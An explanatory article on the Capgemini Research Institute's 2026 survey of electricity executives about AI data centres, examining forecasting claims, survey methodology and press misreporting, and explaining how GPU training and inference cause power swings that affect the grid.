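# The Capgemini report on AI data centres and unpredictable power demand

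## What the report claims and how a power system plans for demand

The Capgemini Research Institute published *AI meets the grid* (2026), a report on data centres and electricity supply, in Paris on 25 June 2026. The institute is the in-house research arm of Capgemini, a French consulting and information-technology company. It surveyed executives at electricity companies about data centres, the buildings full of servers that run artificial intelligence and most other online services. In the two headline findings, nearly 80% of these executives expect demand to become more extreme and less predictable as AI use grows, and 77% say they struggle to forecast it.

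Both findings are about forecasting. A power system depends on forecasts at every range, from the next few seconds to the next decade or two, and the effects of a bad forecast depend heavily on how far ahead it looks.

### Power, energy and how much data centres use

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, measured in watt-hours. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW; 1 MW is a million watts) uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour and 876,000 MWh, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year. Load is the power that a customer or a whole system draws at a given moment.

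Two sites can use the same energy in a year but put very different burdens on the grid. If one draws 100 MW around the clock and the other draws 200 MW half the time and nothing the rest, the second needs lines, transformers and power stations big enough for 200 MW.

Worldwide figures for data centres nearly always measure energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, estimates that data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025. The estimate appears in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, part of an April 2026 IEA report. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of electricity used worldwide that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The share is growing because data-centre use rose 17% in 2025 while all electricity use rose 3%, according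 to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

In April the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. In November it raised the figure to roughly 1,000 TWh, which *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) and *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) both reported. The higher figure comes from *The Stated Policies Scenario* (IEA, 2026), the part of the annual World Energy Outlook that works out where governments' stated policies would lead. Going from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years requires growth of almost 16% a year, only slightly slower than in 2025.

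The Capgemini Research Institute uses slightly different numbers, 448 TWh for 2025 and 980 TWh for 2030. The difference does not affect its argument. But the two estimates for 2025 are 37 TWh apart, equal to about 4 gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) of continuous draw, even though the year had already ended. Even figures for past years are estimates, because nobody meters the world's data centres centrally.

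Annual energy figures also don't show how much of the installed capacity is in use. The institute puts the world's data-centre capacity at 114 GW in 2025. Its figure of 448 TWh, spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, comes to an average draw of about 51 GW, less than half of that capacity. Some of the capacity will have opened late in the year. A more lasting reason, which the IEA points out, is that data centres fill up with servers gradually and often start with a bigger grid connection than they need. A utility therefore can't infer the load from the size of the connection alone.

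### Keeping the balance, and keeping something spare

Generation has to match load from one second to the next because a grid's wires store almost no energy. Conventional generators on a shared grid all spin in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When load exceeds generation, the spinning generators supply the missing energy by slowing down, which lowers the frequency. Automatic controls respond within seconds by raising output at other plants or drawing on batteries. If that fails, protective equipment disconnects some customers to save the rest of the system. A sudden loss of load leaves too much generation, and the frequency rises. A grid operator, such as PJM in the eastern United States, maintains this balance across a region.

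Operators manage ordinary changes in demand well, in large part because millions of households and shops switch things on and off independently, so most of the changes cancel out. A very large single customer has no such offsetting effect. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an October paper by engineers and economists at Harvard, Texas A&M and MIT, measures how concentrated the new sites are. New York City has a peak load of roughly 36 MW per square mile. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, built for the AI company OpenAI, packs 1.2 GW into about 1,100 acres, or about 700 MW per square mile. Parts of Manhattan reach up to 2,000 MW per square mile, but many buildings and cables share that load. A campus draws its power at one or a few points on the network, so a mistake about where it will be built or when it will start affects a handful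 of substations and does not average out.

Long-term planning depends on peak demand, the highest load in a period. Companies must build enough plant and network to meet that peak, even if much of it stands idle for the rest of the year. The 140 data-centre schemes proposed in the United Kingdom could together need 50 GW, according to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, an article from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. That is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

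A system with exactly enough capacity for its peak would run short often, since at any time some plants are broken and others lack wind or sun. Planners therefore aim for a reserve margin:

reserve margin = (generating capacity − expected peak demand) ÷ expected peak demand

For example, a region with 115 GW of capacity and an expected peak of 100 GW has a margin of 15%. If data centres add 5 GW to the peak and the region builds nothing, the margin drops to 9.5%. If the region instead builds 5.75 GW of new plant to keep its 15% margin and the data centres never come, the margin rises to almost 21%, and the region has plant it did not need.

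How big the margin should be depends on how often people will accept a shortage. In North America the common standard since the 1960s has been one day in ten years. Planners check it by simulation, using a procedure that Xie and colleagues describe. For every hour of a simulated year, the model multiplies each generator's capacity by the fraction available after random breakdowns and weather, then adds up the results. Any hour in which load exceeds this total is a shortage. The planner simulates many years and averages the number of days with a shortage. If the average exceeds one day per decade, the region needs more capacity or less load. Planners credit a power station only with the extra load it lets the system carry at the same level of risk, so a solar farm gets very little credit where demand peaks after dark.

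Data centres enter on the load side. Xie and colleagues split the load in each hour into two terms:

load = base load + K × s

Here K is the data-centre capacity, in megawatts, added in a given scenario, and s is the fraction of it in use, from 0 to 1. Planners have long records of weather and consumption for estimating the base term, but little evidence for estimating K and s. A utility that expects K to be 2,000 MW and s to be 0.8 will plan for 1,600 MW of data-centre load. If half that capacity is never built and the rest fills slowly, so that K is 1,000 MW and s is 0.5, the load is only 500 MW. If more projects are built than expected, the region is short of power.

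### The queue and the clock

To connect a site of this size, a developer files a request with the utility or grid operator, whose engineers study whether the existing lines, substations and power stations can carry the new load and what upgrades it would need. Contracts, permits and construction follow. The projects waiting for study and approval make up the connection queue. Power stations and batteries also need connections, and queue totals often combine them with data centres and other loads. The Capgemini Research Institute cites an IEA estimate that more than 2,500 GW of projects, including renewables, storage and data centres, are stuck in queues worldwide, with about a fifth of planned data-centre capacity at risk of delay. Much of that 2,500 GW is supply rather than new demand.

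The institute reports that developers in the UK wait as long as ten years for a connection. Xie and colleagues report that a large AI site typically takes 12 to 24 months to build, compared with three to seven years for new generation and transmission lines.

If a site is due to start drawing power in January 2030, its developer can break ground as late as January 2028 or even January 2029. Work on the power station and the line to serve it had to start between January 2023 and January 2027. The utility therefore commits itself at least one year, and possibly six years, before the customer starts building. Supply problems make power stations take even longer. According to the Capgemini Research Institute, order backlogs for gas turbines at major makers such as GE Vernova and Mitsubishi run into 2028 and even 2030.

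Plans can change a lot within that interval. Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024 at 2 GW. Xie and colleagues report that it raised the plan to 5 GW of computing capacity in 2026. The 3 GW increase exceeds the 2.26 GW that the three new gas-fired units approved for the campus will supply, and it came before even a quickly built power station could have been finished.

A utility can sometimes wait until a project is certain before building a line for it, and a developer that wants the site badly enough may wait too. But because lines take longer to build than data centres, a utility that waits will often finish its line years after the servers are ready. A utility that builds early risks building a line for a project that never gets built. Better forecasting can make this choice less risky, but utilities still have to make it.

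### Two meanings of "unpredictable"

The Hyperion case is an example of realisation uncertainty, which means not knowing whether, when, where and at what size a planned data centre will draw power. Xie and colleagues treat this as one of two separate properties of data-centre demand. They call it "uncertainty" and include in it the question of how far a site would cut its use when the grid is short. Expected demand can fall as well as rise. American Electric Power's Ohio utility cut its data-centre outlook from around 30 GW to 13 GW, according to the Capgemini Research Institute, and the 17 GW it removed had never drawn any power.

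The other property is variation in the power draw of a site that is already running. According to the IEA, the server load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The utility may know such a site's address, contract and maximum load and still face a jump it did not predict.

The two properties matter on different timescales. Realisation uncertainty grows with the planning horizon. A grid operator preparing for tomorrow knows which sites have a connection, whereas a planner looking ten years ahead works from a list of sites that mostly do not exist yet. This uncertainty does harm over months to decades, because companies order power stations and lines on that timescale. Variation causes the most trouble between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. Operators have reserves for that range, but they designed them around older kinds of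 load, and Xie and colleagues expect the most severe gaps there. Swings that last a second barely affect the energy total for a whole year.

The two problems overlap somewhat. Slower variation, over hours and seasons, affects whether a site draws its maximum at the same time as everyone else, so it affects the peak that planners must build for. The problems still need different remedies. A battery on the site can smooth out a one-second swing, but it doesn't help a planner predict whether anyone will build the campus next door.

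*AI meets the grid* describes two sources of unpredictable demand, which are variable AI workloads and "phantom" requests for power that may never become load. The Capgemini Research Institute attributes the difficulty of the 77% who struggle to forecast to these speculative requests. The press release, in the version on the website of Capgemini's subsidiary Sogeti (2026), instead attributes it to AI's consumption patterns becoming less stable and harder to model. Someone who read only the release would conclude that the servers' behaviour causes the difficulty. Rapid changes in load are a real problem for the people who run the grid from minute to minute, but changes within a second cannot explain why a utility's outlook for the next decade is wrong by 17 GW.

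## What the survey asked and what its answers can show

Whether the survey supports either explanation depends on who took it and exactly which statements they agreed with. The Capgemini Research Institute gives most of this information, though some appears only in chart notes and the methodology pages at the back of the report.

### The people behind the percentages

The institute surveyed two groups in January 2026. The first was 612 executives, all directors or more senior, at electricity companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The second was 175 senior executives at companies that own or operate data centres and have revenue above $250 million. The institute also interviewed nearly 20 industry leaders, whom the report quotes but doesn't include in its percentages.

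All the electricity companies in the survey already worked with data centres. This restriction is sensible, since an executive with no data-centre customers would have little to report, but it means that the 77% describes only executives at companies that serve data centres. The figure for the whole industry could be different. The institute also counted executives rather than companies, and several executives may share an employer, so the phrase "80% of utilities" on the Capgemini Research Institute's web page uses the wrong unit.

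Among the respondents from electricity companies, 25% work for vertically integrated utilities, which generate, carry and sell power. Another 24% work for companies that only generate power, and 16% for companies that run transmission or distribution networks. Retailers and aggregators employ 17%, and the remaining 18% work for energy-service companies, which sell things like efficiency upgrades and on-site equipment.

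The institute put its statement about forecasting to all 612 respondents, but it asked only 400 of them, from integrated utilities, power producers and grid organisations, about speculative requests for grid connections. It seems to have left out retailers and energy-service companies because developers do not ask them for connections.

The largest group of respondents, 27%, works in industrial operations, engineering, construction or procurement. Strategy and project development account for 13% each, research and innovation for 12%, and grid connections for only 6%. The chart has no category for load forecasting or system planning, so a reader can't tell how many respondents make forecasts or check them against what happened. A strategy director may know that the company keeps revising its outlook but not know how large the errors are.

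Of the 612 electricity executives surveyed, 232 were from North America, 220 from Europe, 90 from Asia-Pacific and 70 from Latin America. The "global" percentages appear to be unweighted averages of their answers. For example, 352 executives said that electricity demand had risen over the past three years, which is 57.5%, and the institute reports 58%. North Americans and Europeans make up 74% of the sample and so largely determine every global figure, while China, India, Japan and three other countries together have 90 respondents. None came from Africa or the Middle East. Only five of the data-centre respondents were from Latin America. The institute says the survey covered 21 countries, but the note under its charts lists 25.

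The institute does not explain how it found its respondents, how many people declined, how many respondents came from any one company or whether some were Capgemini clients. It has not published the questionnaire, and it does not say what answer options people had when they agreed or disagreed with a statement. The missing response rate matters because the institute called the survey "Powering data centers", and an executive having trouble with data centres is probably more willing than others to answer it.

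### From the answers to the headlines

The public claims about unpredictable demand come from five figures.

| Figure | What the respondents said | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | The variability of data centres' demand will be challenging over the next three to five years | Electricity executives |
| 62% | AI workloads will become more variable and less predictable over the next three to five years | Electricity executives (60% of data-centre executives agreed) |
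| 77% | "We are not able to accurately forecast electricity demand for data-center expansion" | 612 electricity executives |
| 67% | Some data-centre load requests are speculative | 400 executives at integrated utilities, power producers and grid organisations |
| 19% | Average estimate of the share of load requests that may not materialise | The 269 of those 400 who said that some requests are speculative |

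The table omits the best-known claim, that 80% expect "more extreme and less predictable demand spikes", because no published question matches it. The claim is a heading in the report's executive summary, where the text below gives the figure as "nearly 80%". None of the charts includes it. The web page repeats the claim without giving a question, and the Capgemini Research Institute's infographic leaves it out.

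The 80% figure most likely comes from the 79%, the only nearby figure that rounds to 80. If so, the meaning changed, because an operator may find the present swings challenging and still expect them to stay the same. The survey item about change and predictability is the one that 62% agreed with.

If the institute put both statements to all 612 electricity executives, about 483 agreed that they expect variability to be a challenge, and about 379 agreed that they expect AI workloads to become less predictable. At least 104 people therefore agreed with the first statement but not the second.

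A fair headline would be that about six in ten executives expect AI workloads to become more variable and less predictable. This figure is better supported than the 80% in one respect, because the data-centre executives gave nearly the same answer. They run the servers, and a company asking for a grid connection has little reason to describe itself as an unpredictable customer.

Neither item specifies a timescale or a size. Respondents who agreed may have been thinking of jumps within a second, a busy afternoon or a change from one season to the next. The report introduces the figures by arguing that two queries to the same AI model can need very different amounts of computing. That is true, but a utility sees only the total draw of a site handling a great many queries, and a large difference between two of them doesn't by itself show how the total will change.

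The survey also recorded expectations about the next three to five years. TechRadar's *The challenge is no longer only how much power is needed* reported them in the present tense, saying that volatile AI workloads "cause unpredictable peaks and troughs" and are leading to more extreme spikes. An opinion survey can't support such claims about the present, though measurements at running data centres could.

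### What 77% cannot forecast

Two separate results in the report are 77%. The first is the share of electricity executives who say they can't accurately forecast demand for data-centre expansion. The second is the share who believe data-centre demand will grow faster than they can expand supply. The infographic shows only the second, which isn't evidence about forecasting, because an executive can be quite sure that demand will outrun supply.

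The forecasting statement's "not able to" is blunter than the executive summary's "struggle to". The statement is also narrower, because it concerns data-centre expansion, while the summary covers forecasting demand in general. The planning director of a utility that predicts tomorrow's load to within 2% could honestly agree with the statement if the utility had no idea which of 20 proposed campuses would be built.

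Taken literally, the statement concerns realisation uncertainty, because it is about growth that has not happened yet. This favours the report's explanation (speculative requests) over the one in the press release on the Sogeti website (AI's consumption patterns).

That explanation is still the institute's inference, because the statement doesn't include a cause. The closest support comes from a related item, in which some 82% agreed that AI data-centre developers add to the uncertainty by filing power requests with multiple utilities. States also reported this practice at a roundtable on large-load forecasting held by NARUC, the association of US state utility regulators, saying that one proposal often sits in several states' queues at once. But respondents could agree that the practice adds to uncertainty without thinking it is the reason they can't forecast demand.

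The institute could test its explanation with answers it already has, because it put both the forecasting statement and the question about speculative requests to the same 400 people. If speculative requests are the main cause of forecasting trouble, the 269 people who see them should report that trouble far more often than the 112 or so who see none. The published totals don't show whether this is so, because they are consistent with all of the 112 having trouble and with none of them having it.

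Another pair of answers suggests that speculative requests are only part of the problem. The institute asked all 612 whether they have a clear process for telling serious data-centre customers from speculative inquiries, and 43% said yes. Since 77% say they can't forecast the expansion accurately, at least 20% of the sample, or about 120 people, must have given both answers. Their process may work badly, or serious customers may be hard to forecast too, because a project with land, money and permits can still start late or double in size.

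The institute also did not define "accurately" in the statement, so one executive may have wanted forecasts within 5% and another may have been thinking of an outlook that fell by half. It gave no time horizon either, so the same executive might agree or disagree depending on whether they were thinking of next year or 2036.

A clear majority of executives at the companies that build and run the system agreed with the statement, even though the survey's overall figure also includes retailers and energy-service companies. Of the 612 respondents, 77%, or about 471, agreed, and 400 of the 612 came from companies that build and run the system. Even if all 212 of the other respondents agreed, about 259 of the 400, or 65%, must have agreed as well.

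News coverage mostly took its explanation of why demand is hard to predict from the press release. Energetica India (2026) reprinted the release almost word for word. Salivio (2026), in *AI data centre demand outpaces power supply, Capgemini*, wrote that executives struggle to predict demand "as AI workloads create less stable consumption patterns". ITPro's *Energy providers are flying blind thanks to unpredictable AI data center demands* first attributed the difficulty to the rapid expansion of data centres, which is close to what the respondents agreed with. It then gave the release's explanation as a key factor. The phrase "flying blind" is ITPro's own, and the survey did not measure how well energy providers can predict demand.

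### One request in five

The institute's 19% estimate comes only from the 269 executives who had said that some requests are speculative. They were 67% of the 400 asked. Another 28% said that no requests are speculative, and 5% did not know. The estimate varies little by region, from 18% to 21%.

The executives who answered no belong in any average over the whole group. If a request is not speculative it may still fail for other reasons, but the simplest assumption is that these executives would have put the share at zero. Counting everyone outside the 269 as zero gives:

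(269 × 19% + 131 × 0%) ÷ 400 ≈ 12.8%

Excluding the roughly 20 who did not know raises this to about 13.4%. On this assumption, the typical estimate among all the executives asked is roughly 13%, or one request in eight, rather than one in five. The true average could be higher, because some who answered no might have expected ordinary cancellations.

One sentence in the report also makes the estimate sound firmer than it is, by stating that two-thirds of executives believe "at least 19%" of requests will never materialise. But 19% is an average, so unless everyone gave the same number, some of the 269 gave a lower one.

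A bigger weakness is that each executive counts equally, however much power the requests involve. If one utility has requests for 10,000 MW and expects half to fail, and another has requests for 200 MW and expects a tenth to fail, the average of the two estimates is 30%, but the share of requested power expected to fail is 49% (5,020 of 10,200 MW). A planner needs the second number, which can't be calculated from the survey. The phrase "may not materialise" also has no deadline, so it isn't clear how respondents treated a project that arrives four years late at half the size.

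An estimate based on the amount of power requested is much more pessimistic. *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2026) reports that the research company Wood Mackenzie expects utilities and grid operators to commit to only 28% of the 1,066 GW that US data-centre projects are requesting. This doesn't refute the executives' average of 19%, because it covers one country and also reflects how much power utilities are willing to supply. It does show that the average is a poor guide to how many of the gigawatts in a queue to treat as real.

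A later sentence in the press release changes the figure's meaning. One bullet point says, roughly correctly, that around one in five data-centre power requests may never materialise. The later sentence says 67% of executives refer to "phantom" requests, "with around two in ten (19%) of them never materializing", and "them" seems to refer to the phantom requests. If a utility has 1,000 requests, 300 of them speculative, the survey's 19% means that 190 of the 1,000 fail. On the later wording, only 57 of the 300 speculative requests fail and the other 243 become real data centres, although "phantom" suggests that they would not be built.

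Several outlets repeated the error. TechRadar reported that about a fifth of the speculative applications fail to materialise, and ITPro reported that 19% of the phantom ones fail to. Salivio wrote that 67% of executives receive requests "that do not translate into actual consumption" and that 19% of those requests never materialise. This is contradictory because it implies that the other four-fifths do lead to consumption.

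IANS's *AI-driven data centres make power demand prediction harder* (2026), a story from an Indian news agency, merged three results. It reported that 67% of executives said phantom requests, 19% of which never materialise, have made demand harder to predict. In the survey, 67% of executives said only that some requests are speculative. The views on forecasting came from other survey items, with different percentages.

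### How much the answers can bear

Most of the figures come from statements that respondents could agree with, and people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The tendency is strongest when a statement is vague and agreeing has no consequences. All four statements in the chart that contains the 77% describe problems (duplicate requests add to uncertainty, forecasting is inaccurate, over-planning is a growing risk and stranded assets are a challenge), and respondents had no statement to agree with if they thought their forecasts were good.

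The numbers show a small sign of the effect. Even if all 212 people outside the group of 400 agreed that filing with several utilities adds to uncertainty, at least about 290 of the 400 must have agreed too. Only 269 of them said that any requests are speculative. So at least 20 or so people accepted that duplicate requests distort forecasts but didn't say that they see speculative ones. Some may regard a developer who approaches three utilities as a careful shopper rather than a speculator, and others may simply have agreed with the statement.

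Acquiescence can't explain all the answers, because fewer than half of the respondents agreed with some statements. Only 43% claimed a clear process for screening customers, and only 37% said that their companies were prepared to explore new pricing and financing for data centres. Both statements were about what the respondent's own company has or does, which is easier to check against memory than a statement about challenges.

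Sampling error is the easiest uncertainty to calculate and probably the least important here. If the institute had drawn its 612 respondents at random from all eligible executives, the 95% margin of error on the 77% would be:

1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 612) ≈ 0.033

The margin of error is about 3 points either way. It would be almost 5 points for the 67% figure, which is based on 400 respondents, and about 7 for the 60% figure, which is based on 175 data-centre executives. Even on this generous assumption, some of the report's comparisons are noise. The executive summary gives the forecasting figure as 77% globally and 79% in the US, but the sample has at most 232 Americans, and the margin for them alone would be more than 5 points.

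A random sample requires a list of everyone eligible and selection by chance, and the institute doesn't say that it had either. The margin of error doesn't account for bias in who took part, which could be larger. If executives who can't forecast well were twice as likely to take part as those who can, a true share of 63% would appear as 77%. They would still be a majority, but the survey's figure would be 14 points too high, four times the calculated margin.

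The survey is even less able to show a trend. The press release says that forecasting "has become significantly harder", but the institute asked only once, in January 2026, and published no item on whether forecasting was easier before. To show a trend, it would need to repeat the question in later years, or at least ask executives to compare their forecasts with those of a few years ago. It did ask for such a comparison on demand, and 58% report growth over the past three years. Forecasting may well have become harder, given how quickly the requests have grown, but the evidence for that has to come from another source.

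Capgemini also has a commercial interest in the answers. It reports that its energy and utilities business brought in 8% of the group's €22.5 billion revenue in 2025, or about €1.8 billion, and that it serves 12 of the top 20 utilities. It sells these clients consulting, data and AI services. The report argues that uncertain demand reinforces the need for better planning tools, "particularly AI-driven analytics and scenario modeling", and closes by offering to assess data centres' sustainability, a type of service that clients pay for. Because Capgemini sells help with forecasting, it has a reason to ask whether forecasting is difficult, and to put "80%" in a heading where the report's own chapters give 79% and 62%. None of this suggests that the institute invented or altered any answers.

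### Why the survey still counts for something

These executives can see the problem better than almost anyone. Their companies receive the requests for grid connections, which are often confidential, and 81% of the executives say they have detailed discussions with data-centre customers about readiness, timing and capacity. An outside analyst who adds up announcements will miss many projects and count others twice. Most of the executives report that they can't forecast the expansion accurately, which is evidence of a real difficulty, but their answers don't show how large it is.

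The data-centre executives' answers provide a partial check on those of the electricity executives, because the two groups have such different commercial positions. They answered several questions similarly. Besides the near-tie on AI variability, 70% of data-centre executives and 71% of electricity executives expect better cooling to reduce the growth in demand significantly, while 73% and 78% respectively think that renewables alone can't meet data-centre demand.

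On other questions the two groups differ widely. Among electricity executives, 82% think small modular reactors, a type of compact nuclear plant, will come too late for the expected boom, compared with 61% of data-centre executives. Some 70% of electricity executives and 83% of data-centre executives agreed that AI data centres will significantly raise demand in their region. These gaps suggest that respondents read the statements rather than automatically agreeing with each one, which makes their agreement on variability more credible.

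The institute reports no answers from data-centre executives about speculative or duplicate requests, where their answers would be the most useful check. Their companies, or companies like them, file the requests and know how many they intend to use. Asking developers anonymously how many places they had applied to for each project would have been more informative than another opinion from those who receive the requests.

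Black & Veatch, a US engineering and construction company, found similar doubts about forecasting in its annual survey of the electric industry, published in November 2025. Only 19% of respondents expressed strong confidence in forecasting the increase in power loads, as T&D World (2025) reported. (The match with Capgemini's 19% is a coincidence.) The remaining 81% is not comparable with Capgemini's 77%, because it includes people who are fairly confident in forecasts and would disagree that accurate forecasting is impossible. The Black & Veatch question also covers load growth from every source, and its report is about the US grid.

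The two surveys, run by different companies with differently worded questions, both found that confidence is low. Both companies also have a commercial interest in that finding. Black & Veatch sells engineering services to utilities, and its press release, *Increased Load Demand Drives Grid Innovation*, calls for "sharper tools, bolder thinking and faster decisions". The Black & Veatch report has the advantage of being in its 19th year, and if the company keeps asking the same question, it could eventually show whether confidence is falling. KPMG, a third firm in the same business, surveyed 100 senior leaders for a report on the US grid. That report describes the projections that utilities face as "staggering, yet uncertain", but its survey concerns the wider gap between technology companies and utilities.

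A survey by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2024) took a more useful approach. Between May and July 2024, EPRI asked utilities which service requests they had received from data centres, how they processed and analysed them, and how they included them in their load forecasts. It ran the survey because there were many anecdotes but little broad information about the requests or how utilities review them. Utilities can answer such questions from their files, and others can later compare the answers with the actual load.

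## How AI computing makes a data centre's power draw swing

The Capgemini Research Institute says AI makes a data centre's load volatile because some queries need more computing than others, user demand comes in bursts, and nobody can fully foresee the inputs or how the models will behave. Power measurements, unlike an opinion survey, can test whether AI makes the load volatile.

The evidence suggests that the biggest swings come from training, which computes a model's parameters. No users take part in training, and its largest swings follow a pattern set by the software. If the causes above were the main ones, the biggest swings would come from inference, in which the finished model answers users' requests.

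Both kinds of work run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GPUs, each able to draw up to 1,200 W.

### One step of training

A training run repeats the same step for days or months. In the forward pass, each GPU runs a batch of text through the model and computes predictions. In the backward pass, it works out how each parameter should change to improve those predictions. The GPUs then synchronise, exchanging results so that every copy of the model gets the same update, and the next step begins. The run also occasionally saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can resume after a failure.

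Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power GPUs draw during this cycle. They studied fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model and has the same structure. The forward pass draws high power for a short time. The backward pass lasts longer and its power varies more, because a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications going backward and one going forward. While the run saves a checkpoint, calculation mostly stops and power drops to a low plateau.

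Synchronisation causes large swings when a job uses tens of thousands of GPUs. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that computing needs much more power than communication, so the whole job alternates between high and low power at every step. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for server racks, the draw of NVIDIA's H100 GPU falls by 80% almost instantly when communication begins. For a chip with a 700 W limit, the drop is up to 560 W. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a whole facility can fall from near full power towards 20–25% within seconds and recover just as quickly.

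### Answering a request

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy and draws high power for a short time. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The GPU rereads the model's parameters from memory for every token, so it spends more time moving data and draws less power.

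A server handles many requests at once. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, those that started together finished at about the same time, and new ones replaced them together. Power therefore rose and fell in a cycle lasting 2.5 to 26 seconds, depending on the model and the chips. Some of this regularity comes from the test design, since the default setting made every answer 512 tokens long. Real answers vary in length, which would make the cycle less regular.

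Even in these tests, power didn't fall to the idle level between cycles as long as requests kept coming. Steady inference produces repeated moderate swings, without the deep drops that checkpoints cause in training.

### How large the swings are on one server

*LLM-PowerTrace* contains 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs, in which a model answers requests. Wang and colleagues recorded the power of each GPU about every 100 milliseconds on four NVIDIA models. Their controlled tests changed settings such as the size of the model, the length of the prompts or the timing of the requests. They measure how fast power changes by its ramp rate:

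ramp rate = (power now − power Δ seconds ago) ÷ Δ

A GPU that goes from 400 W to 600 W in one second has a ramp rate of 200 W per second. For each run, Wang and colleagues ignore the direction of the changes and report the 99th percentile, the rate that only 1% of the changes exceed. A second measure tests whether the GPUs in a server change together:

synchronisation ratio = ramp rate of the GPUs' combined power ÷ sum of their separate ramp rates

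The ratio is 1 if the power draw of two GPUs always rises and falls together, and 0 if one GPU's draw rises whenever the other's falls by the same amount. For GPUs with similar but independent swings, the ratio would be about 0.71 in pairs and 0.5 in groups of four. In 19 serving runs that split one model across several GPUs, it ranged from 0.76 to 1.01 (it can slightly exceed 1 because it compares percentiles), with a median of 0.93. The GPUs in such a group work on every token together, so their power draw rises and falls together.

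The GPUs' power draw doesn't always rise and fall together during fine-tuning. Their power traces matched closely when each GPU held a full copy of the model, but the GPUs peaked one after another when each held a different set of layers.

For serving, request timing affected the power pattern more than any other factor. Wang and colleagues replayed two stretches of recorded traffic to the same model on the same two GPUs. Under steady traffic, the GPUs stayed near their power limit, with a ramp rate of 35 W per second. Under bursty traffic, they switched repeatedly between about 280 W and 1,100 W, with a ramp rate of 738 W per second, about twenty times as high.

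This result supports the Capgemini Research Institute's argument, but only for a lightly used server. The bursty traffic averaged 1.6 requests per second, which left the GPUs idle between bursts. In other tests with randomly timed requests, ramp rates fell about tenfold once requests came often enough to keep the GPUs busy.

The institute's point about unequal tasks also matters less on a busy server. Once a GPU reaches its power limit, extra work makes users wait longer but hardly changes its power draw. Prompts of 2,048 tokens held one GPU within a few percent of its 700 W limit and produced some of the smallest ramps in the dataset.

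Wang and colleagues also used a log of requests to predict the power drawn in serving them. On recorded traffic they had not used to build their formula, their second-by-second predictions had a median correlation of 0.83 with the measured power. Data-centre operators have such logs, but utilities normally don't.

The dataset includes no runs on more than four GPUs and no training from scratch. The sensors can't resolve changes faster than 100 milliseconds, and the main serving measurements smooth out peaks shorter than a second, so the figures for the steepest ramps are probably too low. These figures alone also can't show what happens when thousands of servers share a grid connection.

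### From one server to a whole site

When many customers share a power supply, the ups and downs in their use tend to cancel out, an effect engineers call load diversity. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with air conditioning. A heatwave raises everyone's use over the same afternoon, but the compressors still switch on and off at different moments. On residential lines, customers' separate peaks typically add up to 1.4 to 3 times the line's actual peak.

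A simple calculation shows how much synchronisation matters. Suppose that a site has 100,000 chips and that the power of each typically varies by 200 W around its average. If the variations are independent, most of them cancel, and their combined size grows only with the square root of the number of chips:

independent: 200 W × √100,000 ≈ 63 kW

synchronised: 200 W × 100,000 = 20 MW

The synchronised swing is more than 300 times larger, even though the chips are the same. If the chips average 1,000 W each, they draw 100 MW in total. The swing is 0.06% of that when they are not synchronised and 20% when they are.

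Training resembles the second case because all the chips work on one job and have to wait for one another. Inference is closer to the first because separate groups of GPUs answer different users. The high synchronisation ratio in *LLM-PowerTrace* applies within a group of GPUs that share a model. If the 100,000 chips form 25,000 independent groups of four, and power draw rises and falls exactly together within each group, the combined swing is about 126 kW, which is twice the figure for fully independent chips but still far below 20 MW.

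However, it is too optimistic to assume complete independence. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of chips would raise the combined swing from 63 kW to about 2 MW. Users share working hours and respond to the same events. Bashir and colleagues note that inference sites scale up together when millions of people open an AI assistant at the start of the working day. As with air conditioning, total demand rises sharply over minutes or hours, but the servers don't pulse together every few seconds.

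### Regular swings and the grid's own oscillations

The harm a synchronised swing does depends on how large it is and how often it repeats. Xie and colleagues looked for repeating swings in five power traces, each from a single server in a public dataset. They calculated each trace's spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency.

In training, the variation in power draw was concentrated at the frequency of the training step, which repeated every 10 to 13 seconds, and at whole-number multiples of that frequency. Inference had a separate peak at about 0.75 seconds. Most of the variation was on timescales of 1 to 10 seconds for training and for inference on stored batches of requests, but it shifted to 10–100 seconds and longer for inference on requests arriving over time.

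In every trace, fluctuations with periods shorter than one second accounted for less than 1% of the variation in GPU power. This can be consistent with the IEA's statement that AI server load swings by more than half of its capacity within a second, because the IEA's figure describes how steep each jump is, while the spectrum mainly reflects how often the pattern repeats. For example, a load that jumps instantly between two levels every five seconds repeats every ten seconds, and about 96% of its variation falls at periods longer than one second.

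Grids naturally oscillate at similar frequencies. After a disturbance, generators in one region can speed up slightly while those in another slow down, and power flows back and forth between them until the motion dies away. Mughees and colleagues put these oscillations at 0.1 to 1 hertz, or one cycle every one to ten seconds. If a large load rises and falls at the same frequency, it adds to the motion on every cycle, and the oscillation grows. Engineers call this a forced oscillation.

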